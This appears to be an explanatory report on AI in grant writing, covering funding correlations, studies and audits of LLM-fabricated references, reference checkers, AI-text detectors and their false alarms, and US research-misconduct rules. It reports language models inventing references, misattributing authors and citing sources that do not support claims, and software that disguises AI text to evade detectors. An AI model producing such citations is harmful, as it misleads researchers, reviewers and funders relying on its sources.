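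No effect appeared at NSF, but a modest one could easily have escaped notice because the sample has only 1,600 submissions and the comparison relies on investigators who submitted more than one. Qian and colleagues suggest that NIH reviewers may give more credit to safe, workable projects that lead to several papers, and that AI helps applicants fit that pattern. They call this speculative and did not test it.

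The extra publications at NIH were mostly ordinary papers, and the difference was no longer significant among the most highly cited 5%. The count covers only the first year or two of each grant, and an important result can take longer. Investigators who started using a chatbot for proposals may also have begun using it for papers at the same time, in which case the additional papers have little to do with the proposal. A count of papers also leaves out the software, datasets and training that NSF grants often produce.

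Qian and colleagues say that all of these findings are correlations. Comparing investigators with themselves controls for stable differences between people, such as talent or taste, but not for the reasons someone uses AI for one proposal and not another. A PI might carefully write a proposal for a risky new project and let a chatbot draft a follow-up to work that NIH has already funded. The follow-up would contain more AI text, look more like recent awards and probably have a better chance of funding, even if the chatbot had changed nothing of substance. The controls don't include whether an application was new or a renewal, so they wouldn't remove this effect. An experiment that randomly gave some applicants an AI tool could remove it.

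### What an abstract leaves out

An abstract takes up about a page of a much longer file. Applicants often write it last, and the Polish survey found that some have AI prepare it. A PI could therefore write 15 pages unaided and have a chatbot summarize them, and the proposal would appear to contain a lot of AI text. A PI could also write the abstract by hand and have AI draft the methods section. The study can't distinguish these cases, and it doesn't cover budgets, data management plans or human subjects documents.

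Weaknesses in the science are hard to find from abstracts. Reviewers judge feasibility mostly from the methods and preliminary results, where a fluent but wrong paragraph does the most harm. Two projects with similar abstracts may test the same idea in very different ways, so comparing abstracts may overstate or understate how alike proposals have become.

The method also detects only wording, so a PI who took the aims from a chatbot but wrote them up without help would score close to zero.

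## Fabricated references: how common they are and what catches them

References are easier to check than a proposal's ideas or wording because anyone with library access can look them up. Suppose a proposal says that drought reduces the variety of fungi in grassland soil and cites a paper for it. The paper may not exist, it may have different authors or a different title from those in the proposal, or it may be cited correctly but have found no effect of drought.

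An invented reference leaves the claim without support. Wrong details in a reference to a real paper are mostly a nuisance, since a reader can usually find the paper by searching for its title, although a wrong author list denies credit to the people who did the research. Citing a real paper that doesn't support the claim can do the most harm, because nobody notices the problem without reading the paper.

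Researchers define "hallucinated" references differently. Some count a reference only if no work with that title exists, while others also count a real paper cited with the wrong authors, so their rates may not be comparable.

### Models that answer from memory

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it without web search. The models had to give the title, authors, journal, year and an identifier, such as a digital object identifier (DOI) or PubMed number. The team looked up every title in four large indexes and called a reference fabricated if it found no such work.

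The models invented 55.4% of the 24,518 references the team asked for. That figure is a poor guide to current tools, because the models tested included small ones and some from 2023. The five models released in 2026 invented 35.3% and got every detail right in 31.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invention, 10.2%, but only because it declined about half of the requests. When it answered, it invented 21.3% of the references. Declining is still useful to a PI, who then knows to search a database.

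Even when a model cited a real paper with the correct identifier, the author list was right only about half the time. When the list was wrong, the model had typically given the correct first author and made up the others. Some models also paired a real title with the wrong identifier. One gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue in heart disease with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics.

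A PI would probably see fewer fabricated references than this. In 50 of the 69 passages, the published paper contained a fabricated reference, so the test favoured places where an author had already made this mistake, perhaps because no well-known paper fitted. The newest model tested also dates from May 2026.

Later models may fabricate far fewer references. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, counted citations of laws or sections that don't exist. Working from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. But a country's laws are a far smaller body of text than the scientific literature, and a guessed section number has a fair chance of being real, so this is only weak evidence about scholarly references.

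The older figures are now out of date. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026).

A lower fabrication rate doesn't always mean fewer invented references per answer, because newer models cite more. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared four pairs of older and newer models without internet access. The newer model produced more fabricated references per answer in every pair, and several times as many in three of them. One possible reason, which the comparison did not test, is that developers now train models to cite what a search tool returns, and the models keep citing without one.

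### What web search fixes

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models with and without web search on research questions, half of them about papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The models had to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge then looked for each source, read the full text where it could, and checked the reference and the claim separately.

| Model | Reference failed | Source did not support the claim |
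|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed around four-fifths of the faulty references, but it left 30% to 52% of claims unsupported by the source. Fan and colleagues blame this partly on papers available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. The judge agreed with human readers on support in about 88% of cases, so the exact figures are slightly uncertain, but that level of disagreement is far too small to explain the gap between the two columns.

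Both of those models are about a year old. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They asked five tools to find articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern behind severe storms in western Europe, because a careful human search had already found 102 such articles. Every article the five tools listed was real. A sixth tool, Google's NotebookLM, listed one that doesn't exist and gave it the DOI of an unrelated paper, but the team didn't score that search because the tool had used the published answers. Two of the tools' reports attached wrong titles to real articles.

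The tools also missed many of the 102 articles, and the best found 42. When two of them could use the University of Manchester's library subscriptions, one found 82 instead of 42 and the other found 79 instead of 15. Checking a proposal's reference list cannot reveal a paper that should have been included but wasn't.

Other tests of search tools are less encouraging. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found that every chat tool except OpenEvidence, a medical one, returned invented citations. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a test in cardiology, found no invented references when researchers asked for up to ten. When they asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%), all after the 11th reference and nine on a new, broad topic. A PI who wants 60 references for a young field is making a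 similar request.

The tools may also differ in how often they search. In the Thai legal test, the models that rarely or never used their search tool were the ones that kept inventing sections, in some cases about a fifth of the sections they cited. A PI therefore can't assume that a chatbot with web search has looked anything up.

AI tools that can search seem to get details of real papers wrong more often than they invent papers. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) found that 3% of 641 references from mid-2025 models were invented and 64% were real papers with at least one wrong detail. ChatGPT Deep Research, which runs many searches before it answers, invented none. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that the default version fabricated 195 of 2,736 references (7%) and that fewer than half were entirely correct.

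### How often people get references wrong

People make the third kind of error quite often. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which almost 17% of quotations in medical publications were inaccurate. About one quotation in twelve had a major error, for example because the source did not support the claim at all.

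This is much lower than the 30% to 52% that Fan and colleagues measured, but half of their questions were about little-known papers, and they checked every detail of a claim. AI probably does worse than careful authors here, though the human figure is not zero. Resnik and Hosseini think people seldom invent the works they cite, however, and know of no reported case.

### What has reached the published literature

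Tests of models give an upper limit on the rate of fabricated references in submitted work, because authors may catch the errors first. Two large audits have looked at what authors published.

Topaz and colleagues published one such audit as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covered papers from January 2023 to February 18, 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of full-text biomedical papers. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), these nearly 2.5 million papers contained 125.6 million references. The team checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier and left out the remaining 23%. They then used AI to separate fabrications from harmless differences, such as an informally shortened title.

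An analysis of PubMed-indexed papers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works. About one paper in 880 was affected over the whole period. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the rate rose from one paper in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The steepest rise began in mid-2024. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

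Publishers had done nothing about 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit. Topaz told ThePrint that most people assume someone is checking.

The audit could not show that AI caused the fabrications. According to Practical Neurology, the team considered other explanations, including deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake papers. The team estimated how many of its flags were right but not how many fabrications it missed.

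In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references by measuring the share whose titles they could not find in several databases, including Google Scholar. Before 2023 that share was small and steady, and came from bad formatting and obscure sources. They attributed any rise above that level to LLMs, so they did not need to decide whether any single reference was fake.

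By August 2025, the rise amounted to 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.21% in biology preprints (papers posted before peer review), 0.39% in physics, mathematics and computing preprints, and 1.91% in social science and law preprints. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year.

Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, about twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. The main reason is presumably that Topaz and colleagues could only catch an invented reference if it carried a PubMed number, and many won't have one. Zhao and colleagues' estimate is probably nearer the truth, because they removed references that didn't look academic, and papers with more signs of AI writing had more untraceable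 references. It could still be too high if authors began citing more sources that databases don't cover.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the fabricated references were spread thinly over many papers rather than concentrated in a few. This suggests that authors accepted some of a chatbot's suggestions without looking them up. These authors tended to have published less than others in their field.

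Peer review doesn't remove many fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of those references remained. In machine learning, *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that 60 of 300 papers sampled from submissions to a leading 2026 conference contained at least one AI hallucination. GPTZero found 50 submissions to the same conference with invented citations that reviewers had not flagged. Grant reviewers are unlikely to do better, since they have just as little reason to look up each reference.

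### Proposals and official documents

There is little published evidence on fabricated references in proposals. The FWF has found inaccurate references in a few applications, but this does not establish a rate. Resnik and Hosseini note that NIH received hundreds of proposals written with AI's help in the summer of 2025 and that some of them may contain hallucinated citations, but they give no count. Qian and colleagues analysed only abstracts, which normally contain no references.

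Outsiders can't easily fill this gap without access to rejected proposals, but a funder could do it fairly cheaply, and without accusing any applicant, by applying Zhao and colleagues' method to its own archive and comparing the years before and after 2022. ORI's 2026 awards include projects on AI-generated fake citations, though these may not look at proposals.

Other documents that professionals sign have had the same problem. Zhao and colleagues point to reports of hallucinated content in government policy reports and court filings. Resnik and Hosseini point to cases in which judges fined lawyers, or firms dismissed them, over invented citations in legal briefs. A signature therefore doesn't mean that anyone has checked a document's sources, even when the signer can be penalized for errors.

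Until a funder publishes a count, the best anyone can do is to work out what a given error rate would mean for a proposal. If each of *n* references has a probability *p* of being invented, and the errors are independent, the chance that a proposal contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each reference independently has a 1% chance of being fabricated, a document with 60 references has a 45% chance of containing at least one fabricated reference (1 − 0.99^60). At a 0.1% rate, the chance is about 6%. The rate that Zhao and colleagues estimate for biomedical papers, 0.27%, gives 15%, and their rate for social science and law preprints gives 69%.

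The errors aren't really independent, because some PIs check every reference and others check none. At the same average error rate, fewer proposals would then contain an invented reference, but those that did would tend to contain several. A more realistic calculation separates the references by source. Suppose a PI takes 50 from a personal library, with practically no risk, and 10 unfamiliar ones from a chatbot that invents 5% of its references. The chance that at least one of those 10 is invented is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%.

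### Checking a reference by hand

The quickest check is to follow the reference's identifier. This catches a made-up DOI, but it catches a real DOI that belongs to another paper only if the person checking reads the title on the page. Many references, such as older books and agency reports, have no identifier.

A dead link doesn't prove that a model invented the web address, because the page may once have existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, examined the links in answers from ten models and agents that could search, all from 2025 or earlier. Between 3% and 13% of the links didn't open and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. Up to 7% more were dead but had once been real. Rao and colleagues wrote a small free program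 that makes both checks, and three models that used it on their own answers cut the share of dead links to below 1%. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors.

The next step is to compare the title, authors, journal and year with the record in a database or on the publisher's page. This finds the invented co-authors that Topaz and colleagues saw so often, but only if the checker reads the whole author list. Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026), in *CiteAnchor*, traced 252 faulty references to the real works behind them, and in 73% only the authors were wrong. A difference isn't always an error, though, since a preprint and its journal version can have different years.

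The last step is to read enough of the source to see whether it supports the sentence in the proposal. A PI can speed this up by asking the AI tool for a word-for-word quotation and a page number for each source. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools the full text of all 102 articles and asked for the same. Every quotation from two of the tools was genuine, while the third changed the wording in 7 of 101.

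Even when the quotations are genuine, a PI who relied on the same tools would cite papers that barely touch the subject. The tools classified between 40% and 79% of the articles that mentioned the Spanish plume only in passing as substantial discussions of it. Careful reading can also miss an error in the source itself. One AI-written review described the plume as warm and moist, as several published articles do, but the paper that first described it says the air is warm and dry. Only someone who knew the field well would have caught the error.

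Reading the sources for 60 references at ten minutes each would take ten hours, about a twelfth of the 120 hours that NSF expects a proposal to take. The PI will have read many of them already, so the reading will take less time than that, and most of it will be for references that the AI tool suggested. Staff in a research office can follow identifiers and compare details, but they can't usually judge whether a paper on soil fungi supports the claim it is cited for.

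### How well automated checkers work

Software can do the first two steps. Tong and colleagues compared several checkers on 3,356 real citations, of which 467 were faulty because the work doesn't exist or an important detail was wrong. Their own checker, CiteAnchor, and an earlier one, CiteAudit, both look up references in databases and on the web and use an LLM for unclear cases.

| Checker | Share of faulty references caught | Share of flags that were right | Share of valid references wrongly flagged |
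|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 72% | 20% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, from memory | 26% | 69% | 2% |
| CiteAudit, with Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 75% | 5% |
| CiteAnchor, with GPT-5.6 Luna | 81% | 88% | 2% |
| CiteAnchor, with an open model | 82% | 75% | 4% |

The figures for GPTZero come from CiteAudit's developers, and Tong and colleagues did not rerun GPTZero, so it may have improved since. Developers also tend to test their own product on the kind of data it handles best. When Tong and colleagues ran CiteAudit with GPT-5.6 Luna instead of Gemini 3 Flash, it caught only 77% of the faulty references, which suggests that a checker's score depends a good deal on the model it uses. Even so, asking a chatbot whether a reference is real without letting it search is clearly a poor check, since this method missed about three-quarters of the faulty references.

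Faulty references made up 14% of the test set but are probably much rarer in proposals. Suppose a research office submits 500 proposals a year with 60 references each, and 0.1% of the 30,000 references are fabricated. At the rates in the table, CiteAnchor would catch about 24 of the 30 fabrications and wrongly flag about 560 valid references. Only one flag in 24 would be correct, but at three minutes per flag, checking them all would take the whole office about 30 hours a year. A checker that flags 47% of valid references would produce about 14,000 false alarms, which nobody would work through.

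A check may flag a real reference because the database omits a co-author, lists a preprint under an earlier year or does not hold the book. A flag should therefore lead to a question for the PI, not an accusation. In 2026, two of the largest machine learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, similarly passed flagged references to human reviewers.

A research office also has to consider that an outside service would receive part of an unpublished proposal. The open-model version of CiteAnchor can run its model on the university's own computers, but it raises about twice as many false alarms and still sends the references to databases and search engines.

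None of these checkers checks a reference against the sentence that cites it. They can confirm that a paper on drought and soil fungi exists and that its authors are listed correctly, but the PI still has to read the paper to see whether it supports the claim about drought.

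## Whether AI-written text can be identified

Funders can look up a reference, but no record shows who wrote a sentence, so they have to infer AI use from the writing itself. This works fairly well across thousands of proposals. Judging a single proposal is much harder, and a funder that refuses AI-written proposals has to do that for each one.

### Word counts in 221,425 abstracts

In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) examined the abstracts of 221,425 grants from NSF, NIH and UKRI, covering late 2017 to mid-2026. Naser compared how often 68 words and short phrases that earlier research had linked to LLMs appeared before and after ChatGPT's release.

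| Funder | Abstracts | Markers per 100,000 words, before | Markers per 100,000 words, after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 96,020 | 274.7 | 417.1 | 52% |
| NIH | 80,496 | 266.6 | 339.3 | 27% |
| UKRI | 44,909 | 224.1 | 344.3 | 54% |

The abstracts and their sentences barely changed in length, so the shift was in word choice. At NSF it was largest in technology translation, computing and the physical sciences, and smallest in the geosciences and social sciences. UKRI's pattern was similar, with the smallest rises in the humanities and environmental science.

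The averages are good evidence that AI changed how successful applicants write, but they provide almost no evidence about any individual applicant. At the NSF rates, a 250-word abstract contained about 0.7 markers before ChatGPT and 1.0 afterwards, or one extra marker in every three abstracts. A PI who happens to use two of the 68 markers is well above the new average without any help from AI. Such individual habits average out across 96,020 abstracts, but can easily outweigh the effect of a chatbot in a single one.

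Naser also looked at abstracts with unusually many markers, using thresholds that only 5% and 1% of abstracts exceeded before ChatGPT. Depending on the threshold, the share above it grew by 4.0 to 8.4 percentage points at NSF, 2.8 to 6.8 at UKRI, and only 1.4 to 3.7 at NIH. Naser treats these increases as a minimum for substantial AI help, assuming that writing styles would otherwise have stayed the same. Some abstracts would exceed the thresholds even without AI. If NSF's share above the 5% threshold rose by 8.4 points to about 13%, such abstracts would make up more than a third of that group.

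The marker rates at NSF and UKRI have recently fallen well below their peaks of 2024 and 2025, while NIH's has kept climbing. Surveys show AI use growing, so the declines are not good evidence that NSF and UKRI applicants are giving it up. Naser suggests that newer LLMs may use fewer of the 68 markers, that researchers may avoid words they know are under study, or that the mix of funded disciplines has changed. Data for the latest quarters may also be incomplete. Newer models are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because NIH applicants have the same chatbots. Researchers wrote most of the proposals behind the NIH grants before the agency's refusal of AI-written applications took effect, so the rise there doesn't show that the rule has failed.

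Naser therefore calls the marker rate "not a stable instrument". It depends on which models people use, which words those models tend to produce and what writers know about the markers. Qian and colleagues' estimate of the share of AI sentences has a similar weakness because it relies on the vocabulary of GPT-3.5.

### How detectors work

An AI detector is software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) describes three approaches. The simplest uses an LLM to measure how predictable each word is. LLMs build sentences from likely words, so predictable text looks like AI output. More elaborate tools compare probabilities, for example by measuring how predictable the same passage is to two different LLMs. The third approach is a classifier, which developers train on large collections of human and AI texts until it can tell them apart. Pangram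 and GPTZero, two commercial detectors that researchers often test, are classifiers.

A detector usually produces a score, and its vendor or user sets the threshold above which a text is labeled AI-written. Lowering the threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human-written text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that an organization first decide the highest false alarm rate it will accept and then look for a detector that can meet it.

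Plagiarism software identifies the source of a copied passage, which an investigator can compare with the proposal. An AI detector's score comes with no such source, so a wrongly accused PI has nothing specific to rebut. Researchers now also use general-purpose LLMs as detectors, and these can quote the sentences they flag as suspicious and give reasons. Quotes and reasons are easier to discuss with an applicant than a score, but a person could still have written a phrase that is typical of AI.

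### Accuracy on text that is all human or all AI

Free detectors can be very inaccurate. Park and colleagues tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT was released. The share wrongly flagged as AI-written ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector, and all four detectors that simply measure how predictable the text is flagged nearly everything. A research office that picks a free tool without testing it could therefore falsely accuse almost everyone.

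Commercial detectors do much better. According to Chicago Booth, Jabarian and Imas collected about 2,000 human passages, ranging from news articles to résumés, and had four LLMs write counterparts. Pangram was the only detector able to keep false alarms to 0.5% without losing accuracy. According to The Decoder, GPTZero and OriginalityAI kept false alarms at or below 1% on longer texts but struggled with very short ones.

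The newest test, *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, December 2026), used more than 36,000 documents, including student essays, peer reviews and academic writing. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English and found 97% of the texts that AI had written entirely. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose LLM working from a simple prompt, also found 97% and flagged one human text. One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer, but the result is consistent with the earlier independent tests.

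These false alarm rates mostly come from older writing, because researchers can be confident that people wrote it. They usually can't confirm this for recent text. When Desai and colleagues tested news articles published after the models' release, the LLMs flagged between 0.5% and 5% of those that Pangram classified as human-written. Some of the flagged articles may be AI-written ones that Pangram missed.

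No published test uses a large set of grant proposals, but one study of university admissions comes close to the task of screening grant applicants. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, analysed 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy, each with about five essays. Among applicants from before ChatGPT, GPTZero flagged at least one essay for 0.8% and Pangram for 0.3%. The rates were much higher when the researchers also counted essays labelled "mixed".

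The more pieces of writing a detector checks for each applicant, the more likely it is to wrongly flag at least one. This matters for NIH because its rule covers any single section of an application. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of human-written sections and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one section in about 5% of ten-section proposals written entirely by people (1 − 0.995^10).

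Formatting can also change the result. Isley and colleagues removed headings, essay prompts and conversion errors before their main analysis, which changed the labels of 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to not AI. Proposals contain far more headings, tables and standard wording than admissions essays, so NIH would need to clean its files carefully too.

Experienced readers were much less accurate than the software. Five admissions officers rated up to 100 essays on how likely AI was to have written them. They would have rated an AI essay as more suspicious than a human one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers controlled for essay quality. This supports UKRI's rule that reviewers must not speculate about whether an applicant used AI.

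### Edited text and disguised text

Most applicants who use AI don't ask it to write the whole proposal. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an LLM rework published abstracts to different degrees. The table covers 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so the originals were certainly not written by a chatbot.

| Version of the abstract | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
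|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| AI rewrote the original to improve the prose | 64% | 38% |
| AI wrote a new abstract from the article | 97% | 84% |
| Any AI version, after software had disguised it | 1.5% | 4% |

A researcher who uses AI to improve their own text is far more likely to be flagged than someone who has AI write the text and then disguises it. Karr and colleagues used an earlier version of Pangram and only one disguising program. They also did not check whether the disguised abstracts kept their meaning, and a garbled method would hurt an applicant in review. Even so, detectors will probably keep missing some of the people who most want to deceive a funder.

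The AI rewriting in this test was heavier than a grammar check, and detectors seldom flag lighter changes. *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of detection in mathematical and scientific writing, tested six detectors. The best one flagged 6% of passages in which AI had polished a tenth of the sentences and 65% of passages that AI had polished heavily. A PI who accepts a few corrections is unlikely to be flagged, while one who has AI rephrase every paragraph runs a real risk, although both may be within NIH's rules.

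Karr and colleagues also tested original abstracts from 2023 to 2025, of which Pangram flagged 15% and GPTZero 9%. Nobody knows how many of those authors had used AI. The rates differed sharply by field, with Pangram flagging 27% of theology abstracts but only 2% of chemistry abstracts. Abstracts with long words and formal academic vocabulary tended to get higher detector scores, while those with numbers and symbols tended to get lower ones. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences in writing style between fields, and a funder that applied one threshold to everyone could treat the humanities more harshly.

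### Writers who work in a second language

The best-known complaint about detectors is that they are unfair to non-native English speakers. In a 2023 study, one detector flagged nearly 98% of English test essays by Chinese students as AI-written, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their text more predictable.

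Falsely flagging text by non-native speakers as AI-written seems to be much less of a problem with good commercial detectors. Isley and colleagues found no higher false alarm rate for international applicants or for those who had to take an English test. The problem also varies by language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) reports that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those of native speakers, the reverse of the English result.

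Editing by a human can still affect a detector's score. Park and colleagues compared manuscripts before and after professional editors corrected them. One detector's false alarm rate rose from 25% to 32%, while another's fell from 17% to 8%. The 13 detectors they tested did not include Pangram or GPTZero, so the size of the effect on those two is unknown.

Translation is the bigger remaining problem for these applicants. A detector that flags a proposal translated by an LLM correctly identifies the wording as AI-generated, but the funder would be wrong to conclude that the ideas also came from AI.

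### What counts as AI text

NIH permits limited AI help but refuses applications that AI substantially developed, so a detector would need to tell the two apart. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors can do this. In the study, 99 people wrote essays and scientific texts in an editor that recorded every prompt, suggestion and change, so the researchers knew where each word came from.

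When the task was to find texts that were at least half AI-written, GPTZero wrongly flagged 11.5% of the texts below that threshold and Pangram 15.5%. These rates are far higher than on purely human text, because many of these texts contained some AI writing and the researchers counted any verdict other than "human" as a flag. Under a second rule, which let AI polish sentences but not write them, GPTZero wrongly flagged 54% of the acceptable sentences and Pangram 60%. GPTZero's figure is partly due to short sentences on which it gave no verdict, which the researchers counted as errors. Still, both detectors did worst on this kind of rule, which many funders have.

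Proposals combine text from several people and from earlier documents. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports small trials in which Pangram 4.1 classified identical sentences differently when the text around them changed. Pangram also classified a published article as 93% human, although the article openly included passages by ChatGPT. A few trials can't establish an error rate, but they are a reason for caution about any verdict on a single section.

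### When most applicants are innocent

Even an accurate detector can produce many wrong accusations if few applicants have broken the rule. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1,000 people apply and AI wrote 50 of the applications. A detector that catches 90% of AI-written applications and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 45 applications correctly and 19 wrongly. About 30% of the 64 flagged applications would be the work of people who did nothing wrong, and the detector would miss five AI-written ones.

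The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last row shows the result if 300 of the 950 had AI polish their prose, as the rules allowed, and the detector flagged 40% of them, which is close to GPTZero's rate for rewritten abstracts in the test by Karr and colleagues.

| Illustrative assumptions, per 1,000 applications | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
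| 50 AI-written, 2% false alarms | 45 | 19 | 30% |
| 50 AI-written, 0.3% false alarms | 45 | 3 | 6% |
| 10 AI-written, 2% false alarms | 9 | 20 | 69% |
| 50 AI-written, 2% false alarms, 300 others polished with AI | 45 | 133 | 75% |

A better detector solves most of the problem in the first row but not in the last, where most wrong flags come from uses the funder permits. NIH received 62,592 applications for research project grants in fiscal 2025. If nearly all were human-written, even a false alarm rate of 0.3% would mean almost 190 wrong flags a year.

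### What NIH has said, and the Humboldt Foundation's objection

In its 2025 notice, NIH promised to use the latest detection technology but did not name a tool or threshold or describe a way for applicants to appeal. NIH also did not explain whether it screens every application or only suspicious ones, whether it checks sections separately, or whether a person reviews each flag. It did not mention detection at all in its explanation for researchers that July. The joint reminders about AI that NIH staff and ORI published in May 2026 don't mention a detection tool, a threshold or an appeal either.

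NIH has a case for keeping some of this secret, since applicants who knew which tool it used could test drafts against it until they passed, but that doesn't justify silence about appeals. NIH already holds applications from before 2022, so it could also publish the tool's false alarm rate on them without naming the software.

The May reminders advise researchers to describe clearly in their applications how they used AI. A PI who does so gives NIH better evidence than any detector could, but may fear that NIH will refuse the application because of the disclosure.

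In December 2025, the Humboldt Foundation considered it infeasible to detect AI-written text. That now looks too pessimistic for text that AI wrote outright and nobody disguised, since Pangram detected 97% of such text a year later. Detecting disguised text remains a serious problem. The foundation also sees no use in detection, and this objection hardly depends on accuracy, because a funder that allows AI gains little from knowing that an applicant used it.

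NIH has more reason to look, since it does refuse some applications, but it wants to know whose ideas they contain. A few tools now try to detect this. *IdeaLens* (Desai et al., 2026) tested several detectors, including its own, on 50 short stories that 17 computer scientists had written in their own words from outlines supplied by an LLM. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized that the ideas came from AI in 98% of the stories, IdeaLens in 68% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. The best result is impressive, but the plot of a short story is very different from a set of specific aims, which draws on a laboratory's own data and years of earlier work. Nobody has shown that such tools work on proposals, and NIH has not said that it uses them.

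Detectors are most defensible as a way to decide whom to ask about their writing. Karr and colleagues recommend weighing any score alongside drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's explanation of the work. NIH could ask a flagged PI for these before it refuses an application. A human author will often have dated drafts and can explain why the team rejected other designs, though someone who overwrites a single file may have few drafts to show. The score is even less useful after an award, because a misconduct finding by ORI depends partly on whether the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, which no detector measures.

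## When AI use becomes research misconduct

A funder may refuse a proposal because AI wrote it, but that alone does not make the applicant guilty of research misconduct. In the United States, the term legally covers only fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and ordinary carelessness does not qualify.

### The US test

The White House science office defined research misconduct in 2000 as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, performing or reviewing research, or in reporting its results. Resnik and Hosseini note that most federal agencies that fund research follow this definition. NIH applicants come under the version in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), a rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes both NIH and ORI. Universities must apply the 2024 rule to allegations they receive on or after January 1, 2026,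 while earlier allegations normally stay under the 2005 version.

HHS defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Falsification is manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the record misrepresents the research. Plagiarism is taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without appropriate credit.

To make a finding, a university or HHS must also show three things:

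- The conduct departed significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community.
- The researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
- A preponderance of the evidence supports the allegation, which means that it is more likely true than not.

Honest error and differences of opinion do not count as misconduct.

"Accepted practices" include those that NIH and its sister agencies establish, so an NIH policy on AI can help show that a PI departed from them. But an application written entirely by AI contains no fabrication, falsification or plagiarism if its statements are true and its ideas aren't copied from anyone, even if it plainly breaks NIH's notice. *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, by the consulting firm Ankura, similarly warns universities not to presume that a breach of their own AI policy is misconduct.

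Pasting a chatbot's prose isn't plagiarism in itself. HHS limits plagiarism to taking from a "person", which can be an individual, a company or another legal entity, and an LLM is none of these. The risk is that the chatbot has reproduced someone's published sentences or their idea. HHS counts nearly verbatim copying as plagiarism if it materially misleads readers about the author's contribution, but excludes short stock phrases describing a common method and disputes about authorship.

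The HHS rule applies to proposals whether or not they are funded. It normally covers only misconduct that occurred within the six years before the allegation, but this limit doesn't apply if the researcher has since reused the disputed material for their own benefit. PIs often copy passages from one application into the next, so a fabricated result from 2023 could still be investigated in the 2030s.

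### Careless or reckless

Few PIs deliberately cite a paper that doesn't exist, so most cases would depend on whether the PI was reckless. Under the 2024 rule, people act recklessly if they propose, perform, review or report research "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". Resnik and Hosseini compare such a researcher to a reckless driver who doesn't care about the danger to others. Misconduct findings based on recklessness alone are rare, and Resnik and Hosseini point to only a few.

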